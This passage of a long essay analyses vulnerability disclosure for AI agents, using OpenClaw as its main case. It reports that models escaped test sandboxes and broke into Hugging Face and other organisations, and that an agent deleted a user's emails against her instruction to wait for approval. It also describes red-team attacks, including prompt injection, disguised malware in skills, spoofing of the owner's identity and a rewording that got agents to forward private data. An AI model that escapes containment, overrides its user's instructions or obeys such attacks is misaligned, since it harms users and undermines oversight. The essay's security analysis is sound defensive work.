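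The Hacker News' *Malicious ClawHub Skills* (2026) explains how the scanning works. If a skill is new to VirusTotal, VirusTotal analyses what it does. ClawHub approves harmless skills automatically, puts a warning on suspicious ones and blocks malicious ones. It rescans every active skill daily in case the publisher has changed it. OpenClaw's maintainers warned that scanning was "not a silver bullet" because a well-hidden prompt injection could get past it.

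Even some crude attacks got past ClawHub's scanning. Unit 42 examined the marketplace between February and May and found five malicious skills it had not blocked. One passed the automated check despite disguising malware as a necessary program, as more than 300 skills had done in the campaign that led to the scanning. Another hid its malware in a file with 22 megabytes of padding, since many scanners skip very large files. The software security company JFrog had described that skill publicly in March, but users could still download it in mid-May.

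The five skills that Unit 42 reported show that ClawHub's defences could miss an attack that researchers had already described in detail. ClawHub removed all five after the report. These cases don't show how many such skills the scanner missed or stopped overall, and Unit 42 belongs to a company that sells protection against such attacks.

OWASP, a non-profit organisation that publishes security guidance, probably did not write its list in response to OpenClaw. Zavodchik and Ganor were already using the finished list to classify OpenClaw's failures on 18 February, less than four weeks after the first reports of exposed installations. Its categories, such as hijacked goals and misused tools, were general enough to cover a newly popular program. The examples OpenClaw provided may have made developers take the list more seriously.

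NIST's initiative also covers problems that OpenClaw had, including how agents prove their identity and what they are allowed to do. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) dates the announcement to February 2026 but does not connect it with any incident. The timing alone is weak evidence that an incident prompted the initiative, since government bodies rarely organise such work in a few days.

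SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia launches NemoClaw, Agent Toolkit to enhance AI agents* (2026) reports that OpenShell, a component of NemoClaw, runs OpenClaw in a sandbox. NVIDIA attributed the release to the growing use of agents and to concerns about cost, security and privacy. The company also sells computers that run such agents, so it had a commercial reason to make agents more acceptable. NemoClaw was still an early test version, according to The Next Web's *Nvidia turns OpenClaw into an enterprise platform with NemoClaw*.

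Malware scanning and sandboxing were already known defences, and the incidents mainly seem to have made people apply them sooner. This is still useful, but a more careful launch could have included them from the beginning.

### The costs of learning in public

Most of OpenClaw's maintainers have other jobs, and Steinberger said the reports overwhelmed them. They used to stop all other work for each security advisory to reproduce the problem, fix it and release a new version. This was annoying when it happened five times a year, but became impossible at 15 times a day. Other projects had similar trouble. In January the developers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, ended their reward scheme for security reports because so many of the reports described nothing an attacker could use.

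Time spent on invalid reports delays maintainers' work on real flaws, so a surge of reports can leave users exposed for longer, even if each researcher means well. ThreatCluster's *Gbhackers OpenClaw Surge Reveals Vulnerability Tracking Gaps* describes how OpenClaw's advisories also strained the CVE system and exposed gaps between its records and GitHub's. Companies that rely on CVE entries to decide what to update could have missed some of the flaws.

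Users also lost features. The developers allowed fewer commands by default and accepted that some features would stop working for people who ran OpenClaw on a single computer, where those features had been safe enough. Steinberger wrote that most of the new protection dealt with threats to shared installations, which most users would never face. Skill authors also lost time appealing when the scanner wrongly marked their skills as suspicious. These appeals made up about 460 of the 700 moderation issues that ClawHub's team closed in a month.

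Steinberger blamed some of these problems on how the security industry gives credit. Researchers can help their careers by getting a CVE number for a flaw in a famous project, but they get little recognition for fixing it. He wanted people who both find and fix a flaw to get more credit than those who file the most frightening report.

Radical Notion's tracking page, *npm openclaw Vulnerabilities*, lists 401 CVE records for OpenClaw. Of these, 11 have a known public exploit and none appears in CISA's catalogue of exploited flaws. Many of the flaws may have been too minor or too difficult to exploit to interest attackers. But CISA's catalogue is incomplete, and VulnCheck had listed OpenClaw's one-click takeover flaw as exploited when CISA had not.

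### The dispute over *Agents of Chaos*

Steinberger's main example of misplaced incentives was the paper *Agents of Chaos*. In February 2026 Shapira and colleagues gave six OpenClaw agents email accounts, a chat server and control of their own virtual machines. Twenty researchers tried for two weeks to make them misbehave.

The *Agents of Chaos* website lists ten security failures. One agent refused to "share" emails containing bank and medical details but sent them when a researcher asked it to "forward" them. Another let a researcher take it over after they changed their display name to the owner's. The website also lists six cases in which the agents behaved safely. The agent that accepted the false name had refused more than 14 attempts at prompt injection.

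Steinberger objected that the researchers had switched off OpenClaw's protections, given the agents broad control of their machines and then presented the results as what ordinary users would get. He designed OpenClaw to serve one trusted person. Anyone who shares an agent with strangers also gives them access to its tools, which he regarded as a known limit of the design, not a hidden flaw. He said the researchers had since added a short acknowledgement of their settings, but the headlines had not changed. Futurism's headline was "OpenClaw Bots Are a Security Disaster".

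In the current text of the paper, Shapira and colleagues disclose that their agents had unrestricted access to the command line, unlike the default, and that their setup ignored OpenClaw's security recommendations. They wanted to show that serious failures can happen when agents deal with several people, which takes only one example. They did not aim to criticise an unfinished product or estimate how often agents fail. They published their raw logs and keep a public list of proposed corrections, Agents of Chaos' *Suggestions*.

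Steinberger is right that the study does not show how a standard installation behaves for a single user. But his defence leaves out the common case of an agent that has one owner and can receive email from anybody. Suwansathit and colleagues also found a related weakness in OpenClaw's own code, so false identities were not only a product of the study's settings. OpenClaw's connections to chat services often identified trusted senders by details that a sender could change. That part of the program accounted for 119 of the 470 advisories.

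Such a study can still mislead people if the headlines leave out its conditions. A company that read only the headlines might have banned OpenClaw or dismissed the findings as exaggerated, instead of following the practical advice to give each group of users its own agent and credentials.

### How one laboratory's disclosure led to another's

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a security test. The test was supposed to isolate the models from the internet, but they escaped through a previously unknown flaw.

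Anthropic began reviewing transcripts of its own security tests on 23 July. It soon found signs that its model Claude might have reached the internet, and it stopped all such tests the same day. By the next day it had identified three incidents in which its models had entered the systems of real organisations. It informed the organisations on 27 July and published its findings on 30 July. Willison (2026), in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, notes that the incidents involved six of the 141,006 test runs that Anthropic reviewed, and that the earliest happened in April.

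Anthropic said that OpenAI's disclosure had prompted its review (Fortune, 2026). The dates support this, as Anthropic found within days the intrusions it had missed for about three months. According to The State of AI, two of the three organisations had not noticed the intrusions either, so they might never have learned of them without the review.

Both companies also changed their practices. The OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), an AI-generated summary, reports that Anthropic temporarily halted some training, strengthened its security rules and reorganised its staff. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) sets out a plan for tighter network access, regular automated security tests, closer monitoring of agents and a central process for handling incidents. These are the companies' own promises, and it will take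 time to see whether the measures work.

This is the clearest case in which one organisation's incident led another to improve its defences. Knowing that OpenAI's models had escaped from a similar test was enough reason for Anthropic to check its own logs. OpenAI did not have to publish attack code.

OpenAI's own record is less encouraging. In May, more than two months before the attack, agents had begun to show the behaviour behind it, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several signs that its models were exploiting flaws and leaving their test environments, or saw them and failed to act. These were the kind of small, early incidents that should have led to better defences. OpenAI's technical report concludes that the safeguards on its public products would have detected the attack,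 but OpenAI had not used them in the research environment.

Rehberger's explanation fits these events, because nothing serious had followed the earlier warnings. But the information may also simply not have reached the right people. Two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, published an independent analysis of the attack, but OpenAI had asked them to cover only 7 to 13 July (Fortune, 2026), so outsiders know less about why the company didn't act sooner.

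### Do the lessons reach other agents?

OpenClaw's failures can help the users of other agents only if other developers apply what the project learned. *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (2026) gives some reason to expect this, as it reports that companies' private agents often borrow ideas from influential open-source projects of this kind or start as copies of their code. A company that copied OpenClaw's code would also copy its flaws, and could often use the same fixes. But it would have to notice each fix and add it to its own version, which becomes harder as the two programs become more different.

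Other lessons concern the model rather than the code around it. *A Systematic Security Evaluation of OpenClaw and Its Variants* (2026) describes tests of OpenClaw and several related agents, including KimiClaw and QClaw. The agents often treated an attacker's preparations, such as searching a network for open connections, as ordinary troubleshooting. Developers could not have prevented this by copying OpenClaw's fixes, because the agent must judge why someone wants the information.

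New features can also introduce flaws faster than developers remove them using lessons from past incidents. Justin Cappos, a computer scientist at New York University, said in NYU Tandon's *OpenClaw's an AI Sensation, But Its Security a Work in Progress* that AI companies have engineers "working around the clock" on features and that security specialists struggle to keep up. Later users may get an agent with fewer of the old flaws but more access to their accounts, which is not necessarily safer.

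### Could staged tests teach the same lessons?

If researchers can find the same failures in a laboratory, users don't need to suffer them first. In *Agents of Chaos*, twenty researchers exposed serious problems without harming any customers, and their work still attracted wide press coverage.

Researchers have also built several standard tests for agents like OpenClaw. *AutoRedClaw* (2026) describes one that delivers attacks through skills, emails and web pages, and another that measures unsafe actions in five imitation applications. Adding new attacks to these tests takes a lot of work, because somebody has to build each task and its environment. The tests can also be unrealistic. One assumes that the user gives the agent the harmful instructions, which is not how most attackers would work.

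Real use can reveal failures that test designers did not foresee. Filev described how Meta's director of AI alignment told the agent OpenClaw to suggest which emails to delete but to wait for her approval before deleting any. Her inbox was so large that OpenClaw shortened its record of the conversation to make room and lost her instruction. The agent deleted more than 200 emails before she could stop it. A test with a small inbox would have missed this problem, but developers can now reproduce it without risking anybody's email.

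A staged test may also fail to persuade a vendor. Khan tested his attack on a copy of Cline's code, but the company did not act until he published. Tests can also cause incidents. OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face during a security test, and Anthropic's models entered three organisations' systems, also during testing, with some of the usual safeguards switched off. Laboratories can avoid much of this danger by isolating their tests properly and watching them as closely as they watch their public products. This would still cost far less than letting customers discover the same flaws.

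## How can the gains and losses be weighed?

Schneier's window of exposure suggests comparing disclosure policies by the total danger to users. *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure* (Arora, Telang and Xu, 2008) turns this idea into a mathematical model to work out how long a body such as CERT/CC should keep a flaw private.

### A deadline for a reluctant vendor

In the model, a social planner, meaning a body that acts for everyone affected, announces a protected period of T days during which it will keep the flaw private. The vendor then chooses τ, the day on which it will release a patch. Rushing is expensive because engineers have to drop other work, so the development cost C(τ) falls as τ grows. Users' losses from attacks, L(τ, T), grow while the flaw remains unpatched, and grow faster once it is public. In simplified notation, the vendor minimises

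C(τ) + λL(τ, T)

while the planner minimises

C(τ) + L(τ, T)

Here λ is the share of users' losses that the vendor counts as its own, for example because victims stop buying its products. Because λ is between 0 and 1, the vendor ignores part of the harm and usually patches later than would be best for everyone.

The planner cannot order the vendor to patch, but it can shorten T. Suppose each attack costs a user $1,000, λ is 10%, and attacks rise from one a day to 100 a day once the flaw is public. A day's delay then costs the vendor $100 before publication and $10,000 after it. If $500 of overtime would finish the patch a day sooner, the vendor won't pay for it while the flaw is private, even though users would save $1,000. But if publication is due on day 30, the vendor will pay the $500 to finish on day 30 instead of day 31.

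If the protected period, T, is too short, attackers learn of the flaw before the vendor can finish a patch. The best period is therefore usually longer than zero but not unlimited, and the vendor sometimes releases the patch exactly when the period ends. Arora and colleagues also found that a longer period does not always produce a better patch. If some users can protect themselves without a patch, the planner can shorten the period to put more pressure on the vendor, but this may harm the users who cannot.

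The deadline works only if the vendor knows about it, can make a patch and bears some of its users' losses. In *The Oracle's Gambit*, Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) list three further conditions. Attackers must not already know about the flaw, the vendor must patch it before attackers find it independently, and users must have time to install the patch before attackers turn it into an attack. Landolt and colleagues argue that AI is making all three harder to meet.

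### An example with invented numbers

In this example, where all the numbers are invented, 100,000 people run a self-hosted agent with the same flaw. Attackers break into one installation a day while the flaw is private. After publication, they break into 100 a day while all installations are unpatched, and fewer as users install the fix. The unpatched share halves every seven days after the fix comes out.

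The number of break-ins after the fix is the area under a curve that starts at 100 a day and halves every week:

100 × 7 / ln 2 ≈ 1,010

If the researcher and vendor keep the flaw private for 30 days, then publish the fix and the notice together, users suffer 30 attacks before the fix and 1,010 after it, or 1,040 in all. If the researcher publishes immediately and the vendor releases a fix on day 3, users suffer 300 attacks before the fix and 1,010 after it, or 1,310 in all. Immediate publication brings the fix forward by 27 days, close to the 29 days estimated for instant disclosure in the study of vendors' patching records. Users still suffer more attacks, because three days of public exposure lead to as many attacks as 300 days of private exposure.

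The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption changed | Attacks with 30 private days | Attacks with immediate publication |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,040 | 1,310 |
| The unpatched share halves every day | 174 | 444 |
| The unpatched share halves every 17 days | 2,480 | 2,750 |
| The agent is hosted, so the fix reaches everyone at once | 30 | 300 |
| Private attacks are ten times as common | 1,310 | 1,310 |

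How quickly users install the fix greatly affects the totals but not the gap between the policies, which stays at 270 attacks in the first four rows. For example, if the unpatched share halves daily, losses after the fix fall from 1,010 to about 144 under both policies. An agent that updates itself would therefore protect its users more than either choice of publication date.

Seven days is an optimistic half-life. The 17 days in the table come from *Internet Explorer Half-life 2013* (2014), in which the security company Qualys scanned its customers' computers to measure how long flaws in the browser took to become half as common. Qualys put the average half-life in 2009 at 30 days and hoped to see less than seven. It later reported that security teams left 63% of critical flaws open after seven days in 2025, up from 56% in 2022. If teams patch at a constant rate, the 2025 figure implies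 a half-life of about 10.5 days. Qualys sells tools for managing flaws, so it benefits from making manual patching look slow, and its customers may behave differently from someone who runs an agent on a laptop.

Publication could also change how quickly users react. If the publicity cut the half-life from seven days to about five, immediate publication would cause slightly fewer attacks than the private period. But in the Kenna and Cyentia study, companies took longer to deal with flaws whose attack code came out before the patch, which gives little reason to expect a faster reaction.

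Alternatively, users might disconnect the agent as soon as they hear of the flaw and reconnect it only after updating. If those who did this were otherwise typical, about 21% of users would have to disconnect for the two policies to cause equal losses. But people who react immediately to a warning would probably also install a fix immediately. If disconnecting prevented only the attacks that came before the fix, 90% of users would have to do it.

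The amount of detail published can matter more than the publication date. If withholding the attack code delayed the surge of attacks until ten days after the fix, many users would have updated by then, and the 30-day policy would lead to about 410 attacks instead of 1,040. That reduction of about 630 is larger than the 270-attack difference between the policies. For a flaw as simple as Langflow's, however, withholding the code might delay attackers by only a few hours, which would prevent very few attacks.

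### How common are secret attacks?

The last row of the table shows why the rate of attacks before publication matters. If attackers break into ten installations a day while the flaw is private, the 30-day delay allows 300 attacks, the same number as three days of public exposure. At any higher rate, immediate publication is better.

*Toward a Theory of Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* reaches a similar conclusion with a model of a hacker, several software vendors and users who decide whether an update is worth the trouble of installing. Disclosing flaws can be the best policy only if the hacker can easily find unknown ones. Otherwise, disclosure gives the hacker knowledge that would have been hard to get. AI tools that search code make unknown flaws easier to find, so they strengthen the case for a shorter private period.

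The rate of secret attacks also depends on who looks for flaws. *The False Allure of "Security by Obscurity"* (Park and Park, 2026) compares open systems with closed ones, which are harder to examine. Suppose a flaw is worth $2,000 to an honest researcher, in rewards and reputation, and $10,000 to a criminal. If examining a closed system costs $3,000, only the criminal has a financial reason to try. Park and Park proved that, with realistic numbers of hackers, criminals are more likely to be the first to find a flaw in a closed system than in an open one.

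Their proof assumes that at least some honest researchers can examine open systems at no cost. It doesn't cover what happens after someone finds a flaw, so it can't settle when to publish one. But they also use "open" to mean that the vendor welcomes researchers, for example by promising not to sue them. A vendor that threatens researchers may keep its flaws out of the news and still have more secret attacks, because fewer honest people are looking.

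### When the vendor ignores the report

If the vendor will not act on a private report, the choice is between publication and silence. Suppose publication would make the vendor release a fix at once. Users would still suffer about 1,010 attacks as they gradually installed it. Silence would allow one private attack a day, so it would do less harm for about the first 1,010 days, or almost three years. If there were ten private attacks a day, silence would do less harm for only about 101 days.

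This comparison overstates the benefit of silence, because it assumes that the flaw would otherwise never become public. If somebody else published it on day 200, users would still suffer the 1,010 attacks, in addition to 200 during the silence. Publishing at the start would have prevented those 200. For a flaw that will become public anyway, waiting is worthwhile only if the vendor or users do something useful in the meantime.

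The calculation also favours publication too much, because some vendors do not respond to publicity. Cline removed its vulnerable workflows within 30 minutes of Khan's post, but All-Hands AI had no fix ready on the day Rehberger published. If a vendor were equally likely to fix the flaw at once or after 60 days, users would suffer 1,010 attacks after the fix in either case, and another 6,000 before it in the slow case. The average is 4,010 attacks, about as many as users would suffer in 11 years if the flaw stayed secret and there was one attack a day. When a vendor has stopped answering, it is therefore much safer to warn users without explaining how the attack works, as Rehberger did with Windsurf.

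Nizovtsev and Thursby view publication more favourably in *Economic Analysis of Incentives to Disclose Software Vulnerabilities*. In their model, an ordinary user finds the flaw and wants to avoid being attacked. If the user publishes the flaw, every attacker strikes one randomly chosen victim. With 100 attackers and 10,000 users, each user has a 1% chance of being hit. The mass attack then forces the vendor to release a fix. If the user tells only the vendor, there is no mass attack, but the flaw stays open and an attacker may find it later. Publishing can therefore be the rational choice, and for some values of the model's parameters it reduces losses for everyone.

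This result assumes that the vendor always issues a fix right after the mass attack and that the fix protects every user immediately. Those assumptions suit a hosted service better than a self-hosted agent. In the example above, 1,010 of the 1,310 attacks that followed immediate publication hit users who installed the fix slowly. Nizovtsev and Thursby's conclusion that getting vendors to fix flaws sooner reduces the need to publish them applies more widely.

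All these calculations deal with one flaw at a time and assume that someone is free to fix it. *When Discovery Outpaces Remediation* (2026) models what happens when AI finds flaws faster than people can repair them, so reports wait in a queue. If a team receives five valid reports a day and can fix four, it will have a backlog of 30 after a month, and a new report will wait more than a week. OpenClaw's maintainers published nearly five advisories a day in early 2026. A publication deadline can move one flaw to the front of the queue, but this delays fixes for the others and leaves the users they affect exposed for longer.

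### Counting later users

Supporters of publication say its main benefit is that other developers learn from the flaw and build safer agents. The calculations so far leave this out. If people later install one million agents, and these lessons lower the risk of an attack on each by 0.1 percentage points, for example from 0.3% to 0.2%, that would prevent 1,000 attacks.

If publication caused the whole reduction, publishing with a prompt fix would lead to 1,010 attacks on users now but prevent 1,000 later, so it would break even with silence after about ten days instead of 1,010. If developers would have made their agents safer anyway, publication would not have prevented those 1,000 attacks, and breaking even would still take 1,010 days.

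The case for publishing immediately instead of after 30 days is much weaker, because developers learn the same lessons under both policies, just 30 days sooner with immediate publication. If people install the million agents at an even pace over two years, they install about 41,000 in those 30 days, and the earlier lesson prevents about 41 attacks. Immediate publication causes 270 more attacks now, so it would break even only if each later attack did more than six times as much damage as an early one. That is conceivable if people give later agents control of company accounts or payments.

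Immediate publication could still be better if developers learned something from it that they would not learn under the slower policy. For instance, companies might redesign their agents after an early scandal but not after a routine advisory. Immediate publication would have to cause at least 27% of the total reduction by itself to make up for the 270 additional attacks.

It is hard to establish how much of any improvement in agents' safety is due to publication, because better models or customers' demands may have contributed as much. Developers may also fail to apply a published lesson, as OpenClaw's developers apparently did with some of their own published flaws, so a researcher should not count the lesson's full potential benefit.

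It is also hard to decide how much weight to give attacks in the distant future. Nizovtsev and Thursby discount future losses, so an attack next year counts for less than one today. This makes sense for a person thinking about their own losses. It is harder to justify when the losses fall on different people, since an attack in two years will hurt its victim just as much as one today would. Uncertainty is a better reason to give later benefits less weight, since agents may change so much in two years that the lesson from a flaw published today no longer applies.

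### Who loses and who gains?

Publication can be unfair even if it reduces the total number of attacks. If it leads to 1,010 attacks this month and prevents 2,000 over the next two years, the victims and the beneficiaries are mostly different people. Someone whose passwords were stolen from an early version of OpenClaw gains little from the safer agent that a stranger installs in 2028.

Economists often count a change as an improvement if the winners could compensate the losers and still be better off, which they call the Kaldor–Hicks test. Publication would pass this test in the example. But the test doesn't require the winners to pay, and compensation would be difficult to arrange here because the later users do not know that they escaped an attack, and the early victims may not know how they were attacked.

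Some early users knowingly accepted the danger. A programmer who reads the security warnings and runs an experimental agent on a spare computer has a weaker complaint than someone who thought the agent was safe. Many people could not have made an informed choice, because they didn't know that a web page could take over their agent or that a stranger could give it instructions by email. Others made no choice at all. When attackers read an OpenClaw user's messages, they also read what that person's friends and colleagues had written.

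Users' ignorance of the risk is another argument against long secrecy. Park and Park quote Schneier as saying that customers used to buy insecure systems because they "didn't know any better". While a flaw is kept secret, people keep installing an agent that the researcher and vendor know is unsafe. If 1,000 people a day installed the agent in the example, 30,000 would do so before the notice appeared. Few of them would be attacked in that time, but a general warning would have let them decide whether to wait.

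Early publication also favours people who know how to respond. A company with security staff can restrict its agents within hours, while a person working alone may not see or understand the advisory.

The people who choose the publication date usually bear little of the risk. A professional researcher can gain a reputation from publishing the flaw and, unlike the finder in Nizovtsev and Thursby's model, may not use the agent at all. The vendor saves money by delaying the fix. Both therefore have their own interests in the date, so saying that they are acting for users is not enough to justify their choice.

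## Which disclosure rules would reduce the losses?

A rule that fixes the publication date in advance gives researchers and vendors less room to choose a date that suits them. Other rules govern how much to publish, or what the vendor must do before publication. Each type of rule affects a different period in a flaw's life.

| Rule | Interval it changes | Who must act |
|---|---|---|
| Early notice that a flaw exists | Private report to installation | The researcher |
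| A shorter deadline | Private report to fix | The researcher sets it and the vendor has to meet it |
| Holding back technical detail | Advisory to first attack | The researcher and the vendor |
| A public notice with every fix | Fix to advisory | The vendor |
| Automatic updates and remote switches | Fix to installation | The vendor |
| Checking that stolen credentials no longer work | Publication to first attack | The vendor |

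### Early notice

On 29 July 2025 Google's Project Zero began announcing each flaw about a week after reporting it privately. The notice gives the vendor, the product, the date of the report and the date the 90-day deadline expires, but no technical details. Willis (2025), who announced the policy for the team, wanted to shorten the delay between a supplier finishing a fix and other companies adding it to products that use the supplier's code. An early notice gives those companies a reason to ask about the fix.

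A company running a modified copy of OpenClaw could likewise prepare to adopt a fix if it knew one was coming.

So far there is little evidence that the notices work. On 3 November 2026, Project Zero's public list, *Reporting Transparency*, showed 57 closed reports from that year. For 46 of them, it gave no date on which the fix first reached a user's device, although the team had hoped to track how long fixes took to reach users. Six other flaws had passed the deadline without a fix, five of them in Google's own Android system or Pixel phones. The list covers products such as image decoders, graphics drivers and operating systems, but no AI agents.

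Willis argued that the notices would not help attackers, because everyone knows that complex software has flaws. This is convincing for something as large as Android, but less so for a small open-source agent, whose entire code an attacker could search with an AI model. Users can also do little with such a notice except stop using the agent or carry on as before. The notice would be more useful if it named a permission they could withdraw, such as access to email, as long as this did not reveal how the attack works.

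Early notice can also conflict with a vendor's terms. Anthropic asks researchers in its bug bounty programme not to reveal even that a flaw exists until the company has given written confirmation.

### Shorter deadlines

In November 2026 Project Zero announced that it would publish every flaw 90 days after reporting it, and would cut the period to 60 days in February 2027 and 30 days in January 2028. Silvanovich (2026), in *Policy and Disclosure*, explained that language models had made attackers more likely to find the same flaws. Three days later, Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) set deadlines of 30 days for serious flaws and 45 days for others, starting in January 2027. Anthropic said it was seeing more rediscovery, but gave no figures. Its deadlines apply to flaws it finds in other people's software, and generally not to reports about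 its own agents, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic Cuts Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days For Serious Bugs*.

A 30-day disclosure rule would require many vendors to work much faster. Of the 57 closed reports on Project Zero's list, vendors had dealt with only 19 within 30 days. At that pace, the rule would have made the other 38 public before vendors had dealt with them.

Vendors also warned Project Zero that they might fix flaws that had a deadline before more serious flaws that didn't, and that some companies might stop trying to meet a deadline they considered impossible. Silvanovich cited these concerns as reasons to shorten the deadline gradually.

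Volunteer developers have the least capacity to fix flaws faster. By 2 November, Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws to 680 open-source projects and knew of fixes for 629, or about 12%. That share may rise as developers work through recent reports. But Anthropic had already left some serious flaws unpublished after its existing 90-day deadline and given the developers another 30 days. The security researcher Marcus Hutchins predicted that maintainers would eventually "burn out and give up", according to ITPro's *Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines*.

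For agents, a short deadline is most realistic when the vendor has security staff and can repair a specific part of the product. It does nothing if nobody reads the report. Another change in Anthropic's policy may help more in such cases. If a developer does not respond, Anthropic will aim to involve an outside coordinator after 15 days instead of 30. If Khan had done this after reporting the Cline flaw on 1 January, a coordinator would have known about it by 16 January, 12 days before the first recorded attack. Cline might have ignored the coordinator too, but there would have been time to try again.

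An embargo can also end before its deadline. Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026) reports that details of two flaws the research firm Calif had found in the programming languages PHP and Java leaked in October and November 2026. After the second leak, Calif announced the Java flaw early, and the developers released fixes the same afternoon. Researchers and vendors should therefore have a warning and a temporary workaround ready well before the planned date.

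### Holding back technical detail

Anthropic and Project Zero both think attackers have become faster, but they disagree about whether to delay publishing technical details once a fix exists. Anthropic will wait 30 days before publishing full details, down from 45. Project Zero has dropped its separate 30-day wait because attackers can now work out many flaws from the fix almost immediately. Silvanovich argued that waiting gives users a false sense of secrecy.

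Under Project Zero's new rule, the earlier a vendor releases a fix, the longer users have to install it before the details are published. With a 30-day deadline, a fix on day 10 leaves them 20 days, while a fix on day 25 leaves five. If the share of unpatched installations halves every seven days, about 14% would still be exposed after 20 days, compared with 61% after five.

Project Zero's argument is strongest for open-source agents. Project Zero (2019) says that a public change to the source code usually amounts to disclosure, even if nobody labels it a security fix. But knowing where a flaw is does not always make it easy to exploit. Calif, which withheld its attack code for specific Java applications, noted that each target needed its own preparation. Withholding similar code could give users more time if an agent flaw is complicated, but not if it is as simple as Langflow's.

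The share of users who have updated is a better guide to when to publish than a fixed number of days. A vendor whose agent checks for updates could count how many users run each version and publish the share who have the fix. The researcher could then release the details of the flaw when, for example, 80% of users had updated, or after 60 days if that came first. The time limit is necessary because some users never update, and a vendor could otherwise use them as an excuse to keep the details secret forever.

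### Fixes without a public notice

Some users pin an agent to one version by turning off updates, often so that automated jobs keep working the same way. Others host an agent themselves and update it by hand. If the vendor fixes a flaw without telling anyone, both groups may see no reason to update and may run the faulty version indefinitely. AWS published its security bulletin about a flaw in Amazon Q 82 days after the fix.

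A silent fix does little harm when the vendor hosts the agent, though customers may still need to check whether somebody used the flaw earlier. When users must install the fix themselves, silence mainly hides the flaw from them, because attackers can find it by studying the fix, as they can with the Linux kernel. Vendors should publish a notice on the day they release any security fix that users must install. The notice should list the affected versions and what users can do if they cannot update.

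A vendor can avoid this duty by deciding that a report does not describe a security flaw. If a vendor refuses to fix an issue, Project Zero publishes its report with the label "WontFix", since there is no longer a fix to wait for. The team says this has led vendors to assess its reports much more carefully. Researchers could do the same when a vendor says an agent's behaviour is intended, while withholding any text that would work as a prompt injection.

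More notices also mean more for users to read. OpenClaw published 535 advisories in less than four months, far more than a home user could follow. Its developers could list minor flaws in one notice per release and send separate warnings only for flaws that need immediate action.

### Automatic updates and remote switches

Automatic updates shorten the time between a fix's release and its installation, without requiring users to follow security news. Some delay remains, because software may need to restart first, as Google explains is the case for Chrome. An agent that runs for weeks on a home server could have the same problem.

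Vendors also need time to test an update, because a faulty one can destroy data or stop the product from working. Silvanovich (2026), in *How to fix a bug in a fix*, identifies testing and delivery as the main delays in an emergency. She describes a faster method called a feature flag, which lets the vendor turn part of the software on or off from its server. In 2019 Apple used one to disable group calls in FaceTime, its video-calling app, after a serious flaw was discovered. This is faster because the vendor can test the software with the feature switched off long before an emergency, and switching it off requires sending very little data.

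An agent's vendor could use feature flags to stop the agent from loading images, running a particular command or contacting unknown websites. This would be especially useful against prompt injection, because it blocks the harmful action even if the model still follows planted instructions. Langflow's users could protect themselves by switching off public workflows while they waited for a stable release, but each user had to hear about the danger first. A remote switch could have turned off those workflows for everyone who allowed the developers that control.

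Many people run their own agent because they do not want a company to control it. A remote switch is also dangerous because an attacker who takes over its server could turn off approval prompts on thousands of machines. Vendors can reduce this risk by designing the switch so that it can only remove an agent's abilities, not add any or weaken its protections. Automatic updates are riskier, because anyone who steals the vendor's release credentials can distribute malicious code as an update. Neither method reaches modified copies that no longer contact the original developers.

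### Checking credentials before publication

If a flaw may have exposed passwords or access tokens, fixing the code is not enough, as Cline's missed token showed. Before publication, the vendor should replace every credential the flaw could have exposed and test that the old ones fail, as Cline now does. The researcher can ask for written confirmation of this test and offer a few extra days to complete it.

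This condition needs a time limit too, or an unresponsive vendor could prevent publication forever. If the vendor does not answer, the researcher could ask the package registry to revoke the tokens, or at least warn the registry before publishing.

Vendors often cannot replace the credentials that users give to an agent. OpenClaw, for example, stored keys to email, chat and AI services, and only the keys' owners or the companies that issued them could cancel them. Users therefore need a warning that lists which credentials to replace, and it is useful even if it doesn't explain how an attacker could have stolen them.

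### Reporting systems designed for AI

Longpre and colleagues built FLARE-AI, an open-source reporting system that lets a researcher who finds a flaw common to several agents send one form to several organisations. The form has up to 30 fields, six of them required, whereas the existing forms they examined had between seven and 53. Early questions cover whether the flaw has already caused harm and whether somebody could use it maliciously, and the later questions depend on the answers. Computers can sort and forward the completed report.

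FLARE-AI mainly shortens the time between finding a flaw and reporting it privately. It does not publish or store the report by default. The reporter can keep a copy or send it to developers, security agencies and databases of AI incidents. FLARE-AI also suggests recipients, and some of the databases allow public disclosure, so a reporter who accepted every suggestion might reveal a flaw before it was fixed. It would be safer if FLARE-AI held back reports to public databases until the embargo ended.

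Longpre and colleagues consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations about their form for reporting flaws. Security researchers in the group used early versions to report real flaws they had already found. They pointed out confusing terms and missing answer choices, which the developers corrected. These sessions tested whether people could use the form. Longpre and colleagues left for later work whether it leads to more reports or helps recipients deal with them faster, and vendors can still ignore the reports they receive.

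In their AI Frontiers article *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) propose changes to the disclosure of jailbreaks, techniques that let a model's own user get around its safety rules. Both test AI models for such weaknesses, and Barton-Cooper reported a jailbreak to Elon Musk's AI company in October 2025 but received only an automated reply. They object to reward programmes that require researchers to sign open-ended secrecy agreements, because these can prevent researchers from warning governments or other affected developers.

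The proposal has two stages. AI developers would immediately open permanent reporting channels and publish their criteria for judging severity. They would also let researchers describe a jailbreak in general terms after a fix or a reasonable waiting period, but the full prompts and harmful outputs would stay secret. Later, an independent clearinghouse would receive reports and notify all affected developers and the relevant government bodies at the same time, under a limited embargo. After the embargo, it would help researchers publish their findings. It would also release figures on how often jailbreaks occur and how long each developer takes to fix them.

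| Proposal | What the public would learn | Who would learn more, and when |
|---|---|---|
| FLARE-AI | Whatever the reporter decides to publish | The recipients the reporter selects, as soon as the reporter sends the form |
| First stage of the jailbreak scheme | A general description, after a fix or a waiting period | The developer, on receiving the report; governments and other affected developers, if the researcher tells them |
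| Clearinghouse | The researcher's account after the embargo, and overall figures | All affected developers and relevant government bodies, during the embargo |

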